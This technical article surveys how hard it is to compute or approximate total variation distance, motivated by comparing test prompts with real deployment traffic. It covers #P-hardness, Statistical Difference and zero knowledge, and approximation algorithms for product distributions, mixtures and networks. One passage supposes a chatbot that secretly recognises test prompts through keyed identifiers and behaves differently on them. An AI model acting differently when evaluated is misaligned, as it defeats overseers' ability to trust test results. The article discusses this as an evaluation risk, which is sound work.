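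The condition v < 2^−n makes v·2^n a valid probability. When v ≥ 2^−n, the reduction puts a coin with heads probability 1/(v·2^n) on P's side and the coin that always lands heads on Q's side, and a similar subtraction recovers the count.

Exact TV is therefore at least as hard as anything in #P. The other half of the theorem is that it is no harder, apart from a scaling factor. Let M be the product of all the denominators in the parameters and their complements, so that M·|P(x) − Q(x)| is a whole number for every x. Then 2M·TV is the number of pairs made of a string x and a whole number between 1 and M·|P(x) − Q(x)|. Checking a proposed pair takes polynomial time, as membership in #P requires.

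### How far the theorem reaches

Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues (2023) note in *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* that an efficient exact algorithm for TV could also be used to count the satisfying assignments of any Boolean formula efficiently. The problem stays #P-complete even if one distribution uses only three different heads probabilities, because Q″ in the construction above consists of n fair coins and two others. TV therefore has no efficiently computable product formula like Hellinger's, unless every problem in #P can be solved efficiently.

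But the proof requires the exact TV distance. With 100 features and ten binary digits per parameter, β is 2^−3000, or about 10^−903. The two TV values differ by at most 2β, so the count affects only the digits beyond about the 900th decimal place. It cannot be recovered from an estimate accurate to one per cent, or even to a billionth. The theorem therefore does not rule out efficient approximation, and efficient approximation algorithms for product distributions do exist. *Linear time approximation of the TV distance between product distributions* (Anand, Benford and Guo, 2026) gives one whose running time grows only linearly with n.

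An evaluator loses little by giving up those digits. The p_i and q_i are themselves estimates, perhaps accurate to two decimal places, so the 900th digit of the distance would be meaningless.

The theorem also concerns the worst case over all parameters, so a particular pair of distributions can still be easy, as the identical coins show. If 500 features fell into two groups of 250, and every feature in a group had the same pair of probabilities, one would need to compare only 251 × 251 = 63,001 combinations of counts. Some richer families are manageable too. For example, *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for a special class of mixtures. The hard instances need many coordinates with many different probabilities, and an evaluator's list of measured features could well look like that.

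### Bracketing TV with easier distances

Long before anyone proved the theorem, statisticians avoided the problem by computing Hellinger distance or KL and deriving bounds on TV. The lower bound TV ≥ H² has an upper companion:

H² ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − (1 − H²)²)

Smirnov's *TV between Bernoulli products, up to constants* (2026) gives a short proof of the upper bound. Each difference |P(x) − Q(x)| equals |√P(x) − √Q(x)| times (√P(x) + √Q(x)), so Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the sum of the differences by the square root of the product of the two factors' sums of squares. Those sums are 2H² and 4 − 2H², and halving this bound gives the formula.

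For KL, the standard upper bound is Pinsker's inequality:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), becomes useless once KL reaches 2, because the right-hand side is then at least 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives a bound below 1 whenever KL is finite. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends this bound when KL is 2 or more.

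The coins show how loose these bounds are. KL is 0.0201 per coin, in the direction KL(P‖Q).

| | 1 coin | 2 coins | 100 coins | 500 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from Hellinger | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.398 | 0.921 |
| True TV | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.685 | 0.976 |
| Upper bound from Hellinger | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.997 |
| Pinsker | 0.100 | 0.142 | above 1 | above 1 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | 0.141 | 0.199 | 0.931 | 0.99998 |

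Pinsker's bound is almost exact for one coin but gives no information from 100 coins onwards. The Hellinger bounds are the most useful for long inputs, since they place TV between 0.921 and 0.997 for 500 coins. But for one coin, the upper Hellinger bound is 20 times the lower one.

KL gives no general lower bound on TV, because KL can be infinite when TV is tiny. A lower bound does exist if it can depend on s, the smallest probability that Q gives to any input. If s is below about a third, TV is at least KL divided by 2 ln(1/s). But s is tiny for long inputs, which can make the bound weak. With 500 fair coins, s is 2^−500 and the bound is 0.015, while the true TV is 0.976.

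The Hellinger bounds are loosest at small distances, where an evaluator would most want them to be tight. In the earlier example of 500 features at 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, the true TV is about 0.036, but the bounds allow anything from 0.001 to 0.045. The upper bound is close here, but for other distributions with the same Hellinger distance, the true TV may be near the lower bound. Kontorovich therefore asked for simple upper and lower bounds whose ratio never exceeds a fixed constant, for any number of coordinates and any probabilities.

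Two papers answered this independently in September 2026. Smirnov's bounds apply to coins. They compare one set of answers drawn from P with another drawn independently from Q. Each feature i on which the two sets disagree adds ((p_i − q_i)/λ_i)² to a total G, where λ_i is the probability of disagreeing on that feature. TV is at most the average of √G, capped at 1, and at least a fixed fraction of that average. The upper bound is exactly 0.10 for one 0.6 coin and 0.171 for two. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues proved a similar result for coordinates of any kind, including tokens from a large vocabulary.

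These bounds give the order of magnitude of TV even when it is tiny, which the Hellinger and KL bounds cannot do. They are less informative for long inputs with moderate gaps. For 100 of the 0.6 coins, Smirnov's upper bound is effectively 1, and Smirnov's paper gives no numerical value for the fraction in the lower bound.

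## Distances between distributions given as programs

For product distributions, TV is hard to compute exactly, but an evaluator can approximate it efficiently. When P and Q are given as programs, even a rough estimate of TV appears to be hard to compute in general, although the evaluator can read both programs in full.

A program here is anything that turns random bits into an input in reasonable time. Examples include a script that fills templates with random names and dates, and a language model that simulates a chatbot's user, since its weights and random choices determine every message it writes. Before release, a developer may well have a synthetic generator for the test prompts and a simulated user in place of real traffic. Both are easy to run, but a program that uses 300 random bits has 2^300 possible runs, and the probability of a single prompt depends on how many of those runs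 produce it.

### The Statistical Difference problem

Complexity theorists study a yes-or-no version called Statistical Difference, in which an algorithm receives two programs and must decide whether the TV distance between their output distributions is at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. If the distance lies in between, either answer is accepted. Any estimator with additive error below 1/6 would solve this problem by answering "far" whenever its estimate exceeds 1/2. So if Statistical Difference is hard, estimating the distance with additive error below 1/6 is also hard.

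Computing the distance can be hard even when both programs are very short. Suppose the first program picks a random whole number r that shares no factor with 15 and outputs the remainder of r² after division by 15. The result is always 1 or 4, equally often. The second program does the same with a·r², for a fixed number a. If a is 4, it also outputs 1 and 4 equally often, and TV is 0. If a is 2, it outputs 2 and 8, and TV is 1. The distance depends on whether a is the remainder of a square.

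Anyone can check this by hand for 15. But if we replace 15 with a 600-digit product of two secret primes, and choose an a that passes a quick preliminary test that half of all candidates fail, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to tell the two cases apart without the primes. This is the quadratic residuosity problem, which cryptographers have used to build encryption schemes. Sahai and Vadhan list it in *Manipulating Statistical Difference* among the problems that can be restated as a question about the distance between two programs' outputs. Another is graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. In that case, each program randomly shuffles the labels of one network.

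### Proving that two distributions are far apart

Sahai and Vadhan (2003), in *A Complete Problem for Statistical Zero Knowledge*, proved that Statistical Difference is complete for SZK, the class of problems with statistical zero-knowledge proofs. In such a proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier who has an ordinary computer and no reason to trust the prover. The prover tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier should end up convinced but learn nothing else.

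Vasudevan (2021), in *Statistical Zero Knowledge*, describes such a conversation for proving that two programs produce distant distributions. The verifier secretly flips a coin, runs the first program on heads or the second on tails, and sends the prover only the output. The prover then guesses which program produced it. The prover's best strategy is to name the program more likely to produce that output, which succeeds with probability (1 + TV)/2, the same as the best discriminator.

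If TV is at least 2/3, the prover can be right at least 5/6 of the time. If TV is at most 1/3, no strategy is right more than 2/3 of the time, however much computing power the prover has. Over 400 rounds, the prover can expect at least 333 correct answers in the first case and at most 267 in the second, so a verifier who accepts when at least 300 are correct will almost never be wrong.

The verifier learns almost nothing from this because it already knows the result of its own coin flip. It could forge a record of the conversation without the prover by flipping the coin, running the program and filling in the prover's correct answer. The forged record differs from a real one only in rounds where the real prover would have guessed wrong, which happens with probability (1 − TV)/2. Statistical zero knowledge requires real and forged records to be extremely close in TV. When the TV between the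 two distributions is 2/3, the error is 1/6 per round, which is far too large, so the protocol meets the definition only when that TV is very close to 1.

The proof of the completeness theorem therefore requires a way to push large distances towards 1 without also increasing small ones. Such a method shows that Statistical Difference belongs to SZK. The other half of the theorem is that a polynomial-time reduction turns any instance of a problem in SZK into a pair of programs whose output distributions are far apart if the answer is yes and close if it is no. An efficient algorithm for Statistical Difference would therefore give an efficient algorithm for every problem in SZK.

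### The polarization lemma

Sahai and Vadhan's polarization lemma supplies the missing step. It combines two ways of building new programs out of old ones.

The XOR construction shrinks distances. In its smallest version, one new program flips a coin to choose one of the two old programs, runs it twice, and outputs both results. The other new program runs each old program once, in an order chosen by a coin flip, and outputs both results. To tell the new programs apart, a discriminator must determine whether the two results came from the same old program. In the four-type example, where TV is 0.40, the best guess about which program produced a single prompt is right with probability 0.70. The guess about a pair is right if both single guesses are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The TV between the new programs is therefore 0.16, the square of 0.40.

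With k results instead of two, one new program uses the second old program an even number of times and the other uses it an odd number of times. The distance becomes exactly TV^k. Unlike the half-sum for product distributions, this one splits into factors, because the difference between the new programs' probabilities for a list of outputs x_1, …, x_k is

(P(x_1) − Q(x_1)) × … × (P(x_k) − Q(x_k)) / 2^(k−1)

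The absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values, and each factor sums to 2·TV over all outputs. The half-sum is therefore ½ × (2·TV)^k / 2^(k−1) = TV^k.

Independent copies enlarge distances. Each new program runs one old program k times and outputs all the results, and the new distance satisfies

1 − 2e^(−k·TV²/2) ≤ TV of k copies ≤ k·TV

The lower bound comes from a discriminator that counts how many of the k outputs fall in the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions. The distance can grow slowly at first as k increases. One instance of an example that Sahai and Vadhan attribute to Madhu Sudan compares a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time with one that lands heads 40 per cent of the time. The distance is exactly 0.20 for both one flip and two.

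XOR alone sends all distances below 1 towards 0, and copying alone sends all distances above 0 towards 1, so neither construction is enough by itself, but alternating them works. The table shows how the distance changes for a pair of programs that starts at distance 2/3 or more and for a pair that starts at 1/3 or less.

| Step | Far pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Start | at least 0.667 | at most 0.333 |
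| XOR of 12 | at least 0.0077 | at most 0.0000019 |
| 265,720 copies | at least 0.9992 | at most 0.50 |
| XOR of 10 | at least 0.992 | at most 0.001 |

The first XOR makes both distances tiny but raises their ratio from 2 to 4,096. Copying then raises the far pair's distance almost to 1 while the close pair's stays at or below 0.50, and a short second XOR reduces the close pair's distance almost to 0. Each output of the final programs takes about 32 million runs of the original ones. This is polynomial, which is enough for the theorem, but it is impractical for an evaluator.

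### When the gap is too narrow

Suppose the far pair's distance is at least α and the close pair's is at most β. After an XOR of k, about 1/α^(2k) copies are enough to make the far pair's distance large, but the close pair's stays small only up to about 1/β^k copies. The first number must be smaller than the second, so the method needs α² > β. This holds for α = 2/3 and β = 1/3, because 4/9 is larger than 1/3, but fails for α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. In that case, after an XOR of 12, the far pair may need about 211,000 copies, but the upper limit on the close pair's distance reaches 1 at about 60,000.

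Berman, Degwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime*, got part of the way past this condition by switching to another distance, the triangular discrimination:

TD(P, Q) = ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x))

TD determines the accuracy of a discriminator that names each source with the probability that the source is correct, given the input. This discriminator is right with probability (1 + TD)/2. In the four-type example, TD is about 0.21, so it would be right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a discriminator that always names the likelier source.

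Berman and colleagues proved that gaps in TD can be polarized even when they shrink like 1/n or any other inverse power of the input length. Since TD always lies between TV² and TV, a gap in TV with α² > β guarantees a gap in TD, but TD can also have a gap when this condition fails. For example, suppose two programs each output their own signature prompt with probability γ and a shared standard prompt otherwise. Both TV and TD then equal γ, so a pair with γ = 1/2 can be polarized against a pair with γ = 1/3, even though (1/2)² = 1/4 is less than 1/3.

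Holenstein and Renner showed that, for TV in general, any method that chooses which programs to run without looking at their outputs, as the one in the table does, requires α² > β. Hu and Liu (2026) avoided this restriction in *On quantum interactive proofs with a laconic prover*, proving that Statistical Difference is in SZK for all constants α > β. Deciding between distances of 0.6 and 0.4 is therefore in SZK, as is deciding between 2/3 and 1/3.

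For each output x, Hu and Liu's proof defines θ(x) = (P(x) − Q(x))/(P(x) + Q(x)), which measures how strongly x indicates one program over the other. TV is the average of |θ(x)| when x comes from either program with equal chance. Entropies of suitable mixtures of the two programs give averages of smooth functions of θ, and Hu and Liu approximate |θ| to within any chosen error by a weighted sum of these functions, with positive and negative weights. The weights grow exponentially as the error shrinks, so the method handles gaps only down to about 1/log n. The case of a gap like 1/n remains open.

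### How strong the evidence of hardness is

Much of the evidence that Statistical Difference is hard comes from cryptography. Bouland, Chen and colleagues (2016) point out in *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* that SZK contains quadratic residuosity and approximate versions of two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Several cryptosystems depend on these problems being hard. An efficient algorithm for Statistical Difference would solve these problems and so break those cryptosystems.

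Evidence of this kind consists of failed attacks, and attacks improve. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affects no production system and doesn't solve Statistical Difference, but confidence in any single hard problem should probably be lower than it was a few years ago. Statistical Difference is at least as hard as the hardest problem in SZK, so it would stay hard if some of these problems turned out to be easy and others did not.

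Bouland and colleagues add evidence of hardness that doesn't depend on cryptography. They consider algorithms that can run a program on random bits of their choice but cannot read its code. They prove that such algorithms need too many runs to solve some problems in SZK, even if they only have to be right slightly more often than a coin flip and their other computation is unlimited. The result doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that reads the code.

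An evaluator with the code for both generators can do more than one who has only logs. One of the standard completeness proofs for SZK converts questions about entropy into questions about TV. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, show that no efficient conversion exists for someone who has only samples from the distributions. Logs also raise the separate problem of limited samples.

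Few theorists believe that Statistical Difference is NP-hard. A prover can convince a verifier of either answer, "far" or "close", in a short exchange, which places SZK inside the class AM ∩ coAM. If a problem in that class were NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger classes built on NP, would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which most theorists don't expect. According to *A slightly improved upper bound for quantum statistical zero-knowledge* (2025), nobody has found a tighter upper bound on SZK.

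The hardness of Statistical Difference is a stronger assumption than the hardness of NP-complete problems. An efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems would make Statistical Difference easy too, but Statistical Difference could turn out to be easy even if NP-complete problems are hard. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), which relies on the hardness of Statistical Difference, acknowledges that this is the stronger assumption.

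The results above concern the worst-case pair of programs. Berman and colleagues also studied hardness on average and linked it to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and which most of modern cryptography assumes exist. Their proof shows how an evaluator could estimate TV with a machine that inverts programs. The evaluator runs one of the two programs, chosen at random, and gives the output to the machine many times. Each time, the machine returns a random choice of program and random bits that would have produced that output. The proportion of answers containing each program gives an estimate of θ for that output, and averaging |θ| over many outputs gives an estimate of TV. So if someone can generate pairs of programs whose distance is hard to estimate on average, one-way functions must exist.

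### What an efficient discriminator can miss

TV takes in every event, including events that no computer could recognise in the lifetime of the universe. Computational indistinguishability leaves those out. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, call two distributions δ-indistinguishable by circuits of size s if, for every yes-or-no test that a circuit of that size can compute,

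|probability of "yes" under P − probability of "yes" under Q| ≤ δ

Without the limit on size, the smallest possible δ is TV. With the limit, it can be almost zero when TV is almost 1.

The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. A generator that turns 128 random bits into 256 has only 2^128 seeds, so it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. Its output is always one of these strings, whereas 256 truly random bits form one of them with probability at most 2^−128. The TV distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 1 − 2^−128.

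Trying every seed gives a nearly perfect discriminator, but at a billion seeds a second this would take about 10^22 years. For a secure generator, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but they exist if one-way functions do, and ordinary encryption software relies on them.

More data doesn't help much either. If efficient tests gain an advantage of at most δ from one input, they gain at most kδ from k independent inputs from the same source, by a classic argument that Marcussen and colleagues recount. With δ at 10^−12, a million inputs raise the limit to only one in a million.

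This can happen with prompts. Suppose the test software attaches a 256-bit session identifier to each prompt by stretching 128 random bits, the live product uses 256 truly random bits, and the prompts are otherwise alike. TV is then practically 1, as it was with the date stamp. An evaluator can see a date stamp and strip it, but these identifiers look like noise in both sources. A classifier trained on millions of prompts from each source would still be right about half the time, and the evaluator might conclude that the test suite matches real use almost perfectly.

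A failed attempt to tell P from Q shows only that one discriminator, with its particular size and training, found no difference, so TV may still be large. A successful attempt is more informative, because a discriminator that is right 80 per cent of the time on fresh inputs shows that TV is at least about 0.60. No discriminator can prove that P and Q are close, but an interactive proof can. Sahai and Vadhan also found an efficient transformation that turns close pairs into distant ones and distant pairs into close ones, so the prover can play the naming game on the new pair. In general, this requires a prover with more computing power than anyone has.

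The wrong conclusion may be harmless here. A chatbot and an automatic grader that decides whether each reply is a failure together form an efficient yes-or-no test. If P and Q are δ-indistinguishable by circuits large enough to contain the chatbot and grader, the failure rates in testing and deployment differ by at most δ. The bound from TV would be almost 100 percentage points, so TV can greatly overstate the danger for systems that run on real computers.

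But the guarantee requires every classifier of that size to fail to tell the distributions apart, and an evaluator has tried only a few, most of them probably much smaller than the chatbot. The chatbot may also have information that the evaluator's classifier lacks. In a variant of the example, the second half of each test identifier is a scrambled version of the first half, computed with a secret key. Without the key, the identifiers still look random. A chatbot whose training data happened to include the key could in principle recognise every test prompt and behave differently on it, while every outside classifier found no difference.

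### Whether real prompts behave like this

The hardness results show that, under the usual assumptions, every efficient algorithm fails on some pairs of programs. They give no reason to think that a typical prompt generator and a typical simulated user form such a pair. Cryptographers design hard pairs deliberately, whereas ordinary users don't write their requests to be hard to distinguish from test prompts. Exam questions differ from real requests in topic, length and spelling, and simple tests detect such differences.

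Real prompts contain some of this awkward material, such as passwords, encrypted files and identifiers pasted in with an error message. Synthetic suites contain more of it than their authors may realise, because scripts usually make their random choices with a pseudorandom generator. A script with a 32-bit seed can produce at most 4.3 billion different suites of 4,000 prompts, even if its templates allow far more. The distance between the script's true distribution over whole suites and the one its author has in mind is therefore almost 1. This seems unlikely to change a chatbot's failure rate.

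In cases like these, the undetectable part of the distance seems to matter little, and the part that matters is probably easier to detect. This is a guess about how people write prompts, and no theorem supports it. An evaluator who wants a guarantee has to know more about P and Q than that some program generates them. The hard pair at the start of this section needed a program that multiplies very large numbers. Models such as Bayesian networks, hidden Markov models and Ising models have a more restricted structure, and for some of them the distance can be approximated efficiently.

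## Which families of distributions allow efficient approximation

An evaluator who knows the parameters of both distributions can do more than one who has only a program for each, but how much more depends on the family. For some families, fast algorithms approximate TV distance to within relative error ε, however small the distance is. For others that look only slightly richer, fast algorithms can achieve additive error at best, and for a few they can't achieve even that under standard assumptions.

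### Why plain sampling fails when the distance is tiny

TV is the sum of the positive differences P(x) − Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) turns the sum into an average:

TV(P, Q) = average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)), for x drawn from P

For many families, a computer can quickly draw x and compute both probabilities, so it can average this expression over m draws. Each draw contributes a number between 0 and 1, so 10,000 draws reduce the additive error to about 0.01.

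Suppose that one feature occurs in one test prompt in a billion and never in real use, while all other features are equally frequent in testing and in use. TV is then 10^−9. A draw contributes 1 if it has the rare feature and 0 otherwise, so a million draws will almost certainly average to exactly 0. Getting within 10 per cent of the true value would take about 100 billion draws. If the parameters have 100 binary digits, TV can be as small as 2^−100, and no feasible number of draws would be enough. *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* gives this as the reason direct sampling achieves only additive error.

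### Independent coordinates

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance*, found the first FPRAS for all product distributions. Their algorithm spends its draws on inputs that can contribute to the distance. It starts from a coupling that treats every coordinate separately, making X and Y agree on each feature as often as that feature's two frequencies allow. The probability that X and Y differ somewhere is then

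D = 1 − (1 − TV_1)(1 − TV_2) … (1 − TV_n)

where TV_i is the distance for feature i alone. Computing D takes only n multiplications. D is never below TV, because no coupling has a mismatch probability below TV. It is also at most n times TV, because D is at most the sum of the n separate distances and none of them exceeds TV. It usually does overshoot, since the best coupling can also link the first coordinate of X to the second coordinate of Y, as Feng (2023), in *Approximating the total variation distance between two product distributions*, points out.

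Sampling now only has to find the ratio TV/D, which lies between 1/n and 1. The algorithm draws pairs from the coupling on the condition that X and Y differ, keeps X, and records

f(x) = max(0, P(x) − Q(x)) / (probability that X = x and Y ≠ x)

The average of f is TV/D. The value of f never exceeds 1, because any coupling can match at most Q(x) of the probability that P gives to x, which leaves at least P(x) − Q(x) unmatched. Since f lies between 0 and 1 and its average is at least 1/n, about 10n/ε² draws are enough to estimate that average with relative error ε with probability at least 0.9. Taking the median of several such batches can make the probability of a larger error as small as desired.

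Sampling conditional on a rare event normally requires drawing samples until the event occurs, but when the coordinates are independent, the algorithm can sample from the conditional distribution directly. It computes the exact conditional probability of each value of the first coordinate, using products like the one in D, and picks a value with those probabilities. It then does the same for the second coordinate given the first, and so on. In the one-in-a-billion example, every X drawn this way has the rare feature and f is always 1, so a single draw gives the right answer, D = 10^−9.

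This algorithm can fail if the draws are unlucky. In 2023 Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a deterministic scheme for yes-or-no features, but it works only if one distribution uses a fixed number of different probabilities. *On Deterministically Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Feng, Liu and Liu, 2023) removed that restriction. Its algorithm keeps a table of the possible values of the likelihood ratio R = P(x)/Q(x), for x drawn from Q, and their probabilities. The table determines TV, which is the average of max(0, 1 − R). For one coin with heads probability 0.6 under P and 0.5 under Q, R is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so TV is ½ × 0.2 = 0.10. A second identical coin multiplies R by another 1.2 or 0.8, so R becomes 1.44 with probability ¼, 0.96 with probability ½ or 0.64 with probability ¼, and TV is 0.11.

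With 500 different coins, the exact table could have 2^500 rows. So after each coordinate the algorithm groups the ratios into narrow intervals and replaces all the rows in an interval with a single row at their weighted average. If the interval lies entirely on one side of 1, merging doesn't change the distance at that step. For example, merging 0.96 and 0.64 gives a ratio of 0.853 with probability ¾, so the distance is still ¾ × (1 − 0.853) = 0.11. The error appears later, when a new coordinate would have pushed one of the merged ratios past 1 but not the other. With a third coin, the merged table gives a distance of 0.119 instead of the correct 0.148.

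The algorithm would not merge those two ratios, because it merges only ratios whose distances from 1 are nearly equal in relative terms. Its intervals therefore become narrower towards 1, and each round of merging reduces the computed distance by at most a fraction ε/n of TV. The running time grows like n²/ε, with logarithmic factors that include the logarithm of 1/TV. Because merging never increases the distance, the answer is always a lower bound, not just with high probability. An evaluator who gets 0.30 can state that TV is at least 0.30.

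The fastest method, from July 2026, returns to random sampling. The algorithm in *Linear time approximation of the TV distance between product distributions* flips a fair coin to choose P or Q, draws an input from that source and reveals it one coordinate at a time. After each coordinate, it updates α, the probability that the input came from P given the coordinates revealed so far. |2α − 1| measures the confidence of the best discriminator between P and Q. It starts at 0, and its average over draws after the last coordinate is exactly the TV distance.

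Before revealing each coordinate, the algorithm computes the expected rise in confidence, and it adds up these expected rises over the run. The total has the same average as the final confidence but varies far less. Its standard deviation never exceeds TV for any n, so a batch needs only about 4/ε² runs. Averaging the final confidence itself would again need too many runs when TV is small.

The example of two 0.6 coins, where TV is 0.11, shows the difference between the three random methods.

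| Method | Possible estimates from one draw | Draws needed for relative error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling from P | 0 or 0.306 | order of 1/(TV × ε²) |
| Coupling | 0 or 0.19 | order of n/ε² |
| Summing expected rises | 0.100 or 0.118 | order of 1/ε² |

For 500 features and an error of one per cent, the bound is 50 million draws per batch for the coupling method and 40,000 for the newest method. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the new algorithm from a single prompt, after its three human collaborators had reduced the running time for coins to about n^1.3. The dependence on n can't improve much further, because any algorithm with this guarantee has to read a constant fraction of the parameters.

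### Mixtures

Features of real prompts, such as code and brackets, often occur together because the same type of prompt contains both. A mixture of product distributions models this kind of dependence. Each prompt belongs to a hidden component, such as its type, and its features are drawn independently with frequencies specific to that component. If each of the four types in the running example has its own frequencies for 100 yes-or-no features, then P and Q are each mixtures of four product distributions. Let k be the total number of components in P and Q, which is 8 here.

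Different parameters can describe the same mixture. For example, an even mixture of two coins with heads probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 is a fair coin. *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why it isn't obvious how to check even whether TV is zero, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for that check. *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (May 2026) gives an FPRAS, but k appears in the exponent of its running time. With 100 features and k = 8, the bound exceeds 10^32 steps before the factor of 1/ε².

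In September 2026 Bhattacharyya and colleagues removed k from the exponent with a method called domain reduction. The algorithm builds inputs one coordinate at a time. It describes each prefix (the values of the first t coordinates) by the feature vector (v_1, …, v_k), where v_i is the prefix's probability under the i-th of the k components.

Consider any suffix that could complete the prefix. Under each component, it multiplies the prefix's probability by the probability of the suffix. The difference between P and Q for the complete input x is therefore a weighted sum of the k numbers,

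P(x) − Q(x) = y_1·v_1 + y_2·v_2 + … + y_k·v_k

where the coefficients y_1, …, y_k depend only on the suffix and the mixing proportions, with a minus sign for Q's components. In other words, every suffix is a linear query on the prefix vectors. To get TV right, the algorithm has to preserve one total for each suffix, namely the sum of |y_1·v_1 + … + y_k·v_k| over all prefixes.

The algorithm hasn't yet processed any of the exponentially many suffixes, so it keeps a small set of weighted prefixes that gives nearly the right total for every possible list of k coefficients, whether or not a suffix produces that list. Such a set exists because the vectors have only k dimensions. With the 0.6 coins and k = 2, the prefixes HT and TH both have the vector (0.24, 0.25), so one of them with weight 2 can replace both for every list of coefficients. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction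 can nearly replace each other, and a huge collection of vectors in eight dimensions contains many such pairs.

The algorithm uses Lewis-weight sampling to choose which prefixes to keep. Roughly, the Lewis weight of a prefix bounds the largest share of the total that it can have under any query, and prefixes with higher Lewis weights are more likely to be kept. A prefix that dominates the total under even one query is therefore very likely to be kept, while one of a thousand near-copies probably isn't. The algorithm divides each kept prefix's contribution by the probability of keeping it, so the totals remain correct on average. It then extends each kept prefix by every possible value of the next coordinate, samples again, and repeats until the end of the input. If each round has relative error at most ε/(3n), the final error is at most ε.

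The number of surviving prefixes grows like k·log k·n²/ε², times another logarithmic factor. For k = 8, n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is over a billion prefixes if the hidden constants are near 1. This is far below 10^32 steps, but still a large computation. The guarantee is secure because Bhattacharyya and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

*On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) avoids random sampling by merging vectors that point in nearly the same direction. When k = 2, a vector's direction is the likelihood ratio of the prefix, so the method extends the merging of ratios to more dimensions. Its running time grows like (n/ε)^(2k), which is polynomial only if k is fixed.

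Mixtures of Boolean subcubes even allow exact computation. Within each component, every feature is always present, never present or present exactly half the time. A script that fixes some fields of a template and flips a fair coin for the others produces such a component. P(x) − Q(x) can take at most 2^k different values, and *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* describes how to count the inputs that give each value in time proportional to n·k·3^k. For n = 100 and k = 8, that is about five million steps. Exact computation becomes #P-hard again when the number of components grows in proportion to n.

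### Probabilistic circuits

Domain reduction also works for some probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution over many coordinates from distributions over single ones. A sum gate takes a weighted average of its inputs to form a mixture, and a product gate multiplies its inputs, treating them as independent. Nesting these gates gives mixtures within mixtures. For instance, a prompt's topic might determine its usual length and its region might determine its language, with a further mixture linking the two.

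The method needs three conditions:

- Both circuits are smooth, meaning that all inputs to a sum gate cover the same coordinates.
- Both are decomposable, meaning that the inputs to a product gate have no coordinate in common.
- Both follow the same v-tree, a binary tree that splits the coordinates into two groups, then splits each group again, down to single coordinates. Every product gate must divide its coordinates as the tree does.

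The circuits may otherwise have completely different gates and wiring. The conditions ensure that every query stays linear. A sum gate only forms weighted sums of numbers already in the feature vector, so a set of survivors that works before the gate also works after it. A product gate multiplies a number from one group of coordinates by a number from the other, so the result is a linear query on each group when the other is held fixed. The algorithm can therefore reduce each group separately, pair up the survivors and sample again. An evaluator who fits circuits to two collections of prompts would benefit from choosing a shared tree first, because circuits fitted separately will probably not have the same one.

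### Networks and Gaussians

In a Markov chain, each coordinate depends only on the one before it. The sequence of turn types in a conversation (question, correction, thanks) might roughly follow such a chain. Feng, Liu and Liu's merging method extends to Markov chains, but its running time is multiplied by the number of values a coordinate can take. In September 2026, Fu extended this to mixtures of a fixed number of chains.

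A Bayesian network allows more varied dependence. Arrows connect its coordinates without forming cycles, and a coordinate's parents are those with arrows into it. For example, country and age group might both be parents of topic. Each coordinate has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete input, so plain sampling can approximate the distance with additive error for every Bayesian network.

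Whether relative error is feasible depends on inference, which is computing the probability of a partial description, such as "in Spanish and about tax". Feng, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems*, describe an earlier result for two networks with the same graph, which gives an FPRAS whenever exact inference takes polynomial time. Broadly, it uses inference where the coupling method used independence, to compute the probability of a mismatch and to draw inputs given that a mismatch occurs. Inference is fast if the graph has bounded treewidth, meaning that it is close to a tree.

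Without such a condition the problem is NP-hard, even when no coordinate has more than two parents. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved this by encoding a logical formula in a network. Its n variables are fair coins, and further coordinates compute the formula step by step from their values. One last coordinate is a fair coin under P. Under Q it is always 1 if the formula is true, and a fair coin if the formula is false. The two distributions therefore differ only on inputs that make the formula true, and

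TV = (number of solutions of the formula) / 2^(n+1)

The TV distance is 2^−101 for a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, and 0 for a formula with no solution. An additive estimator can return 0 in both cases and still meet its guarantee. A relative estimator has to return a positive number in the first case and 0 in the second, so it would solve an NP-complete problem. Both networks in the proof have the same graph, so the obstacle here is inference, not a mismatch between graphs.

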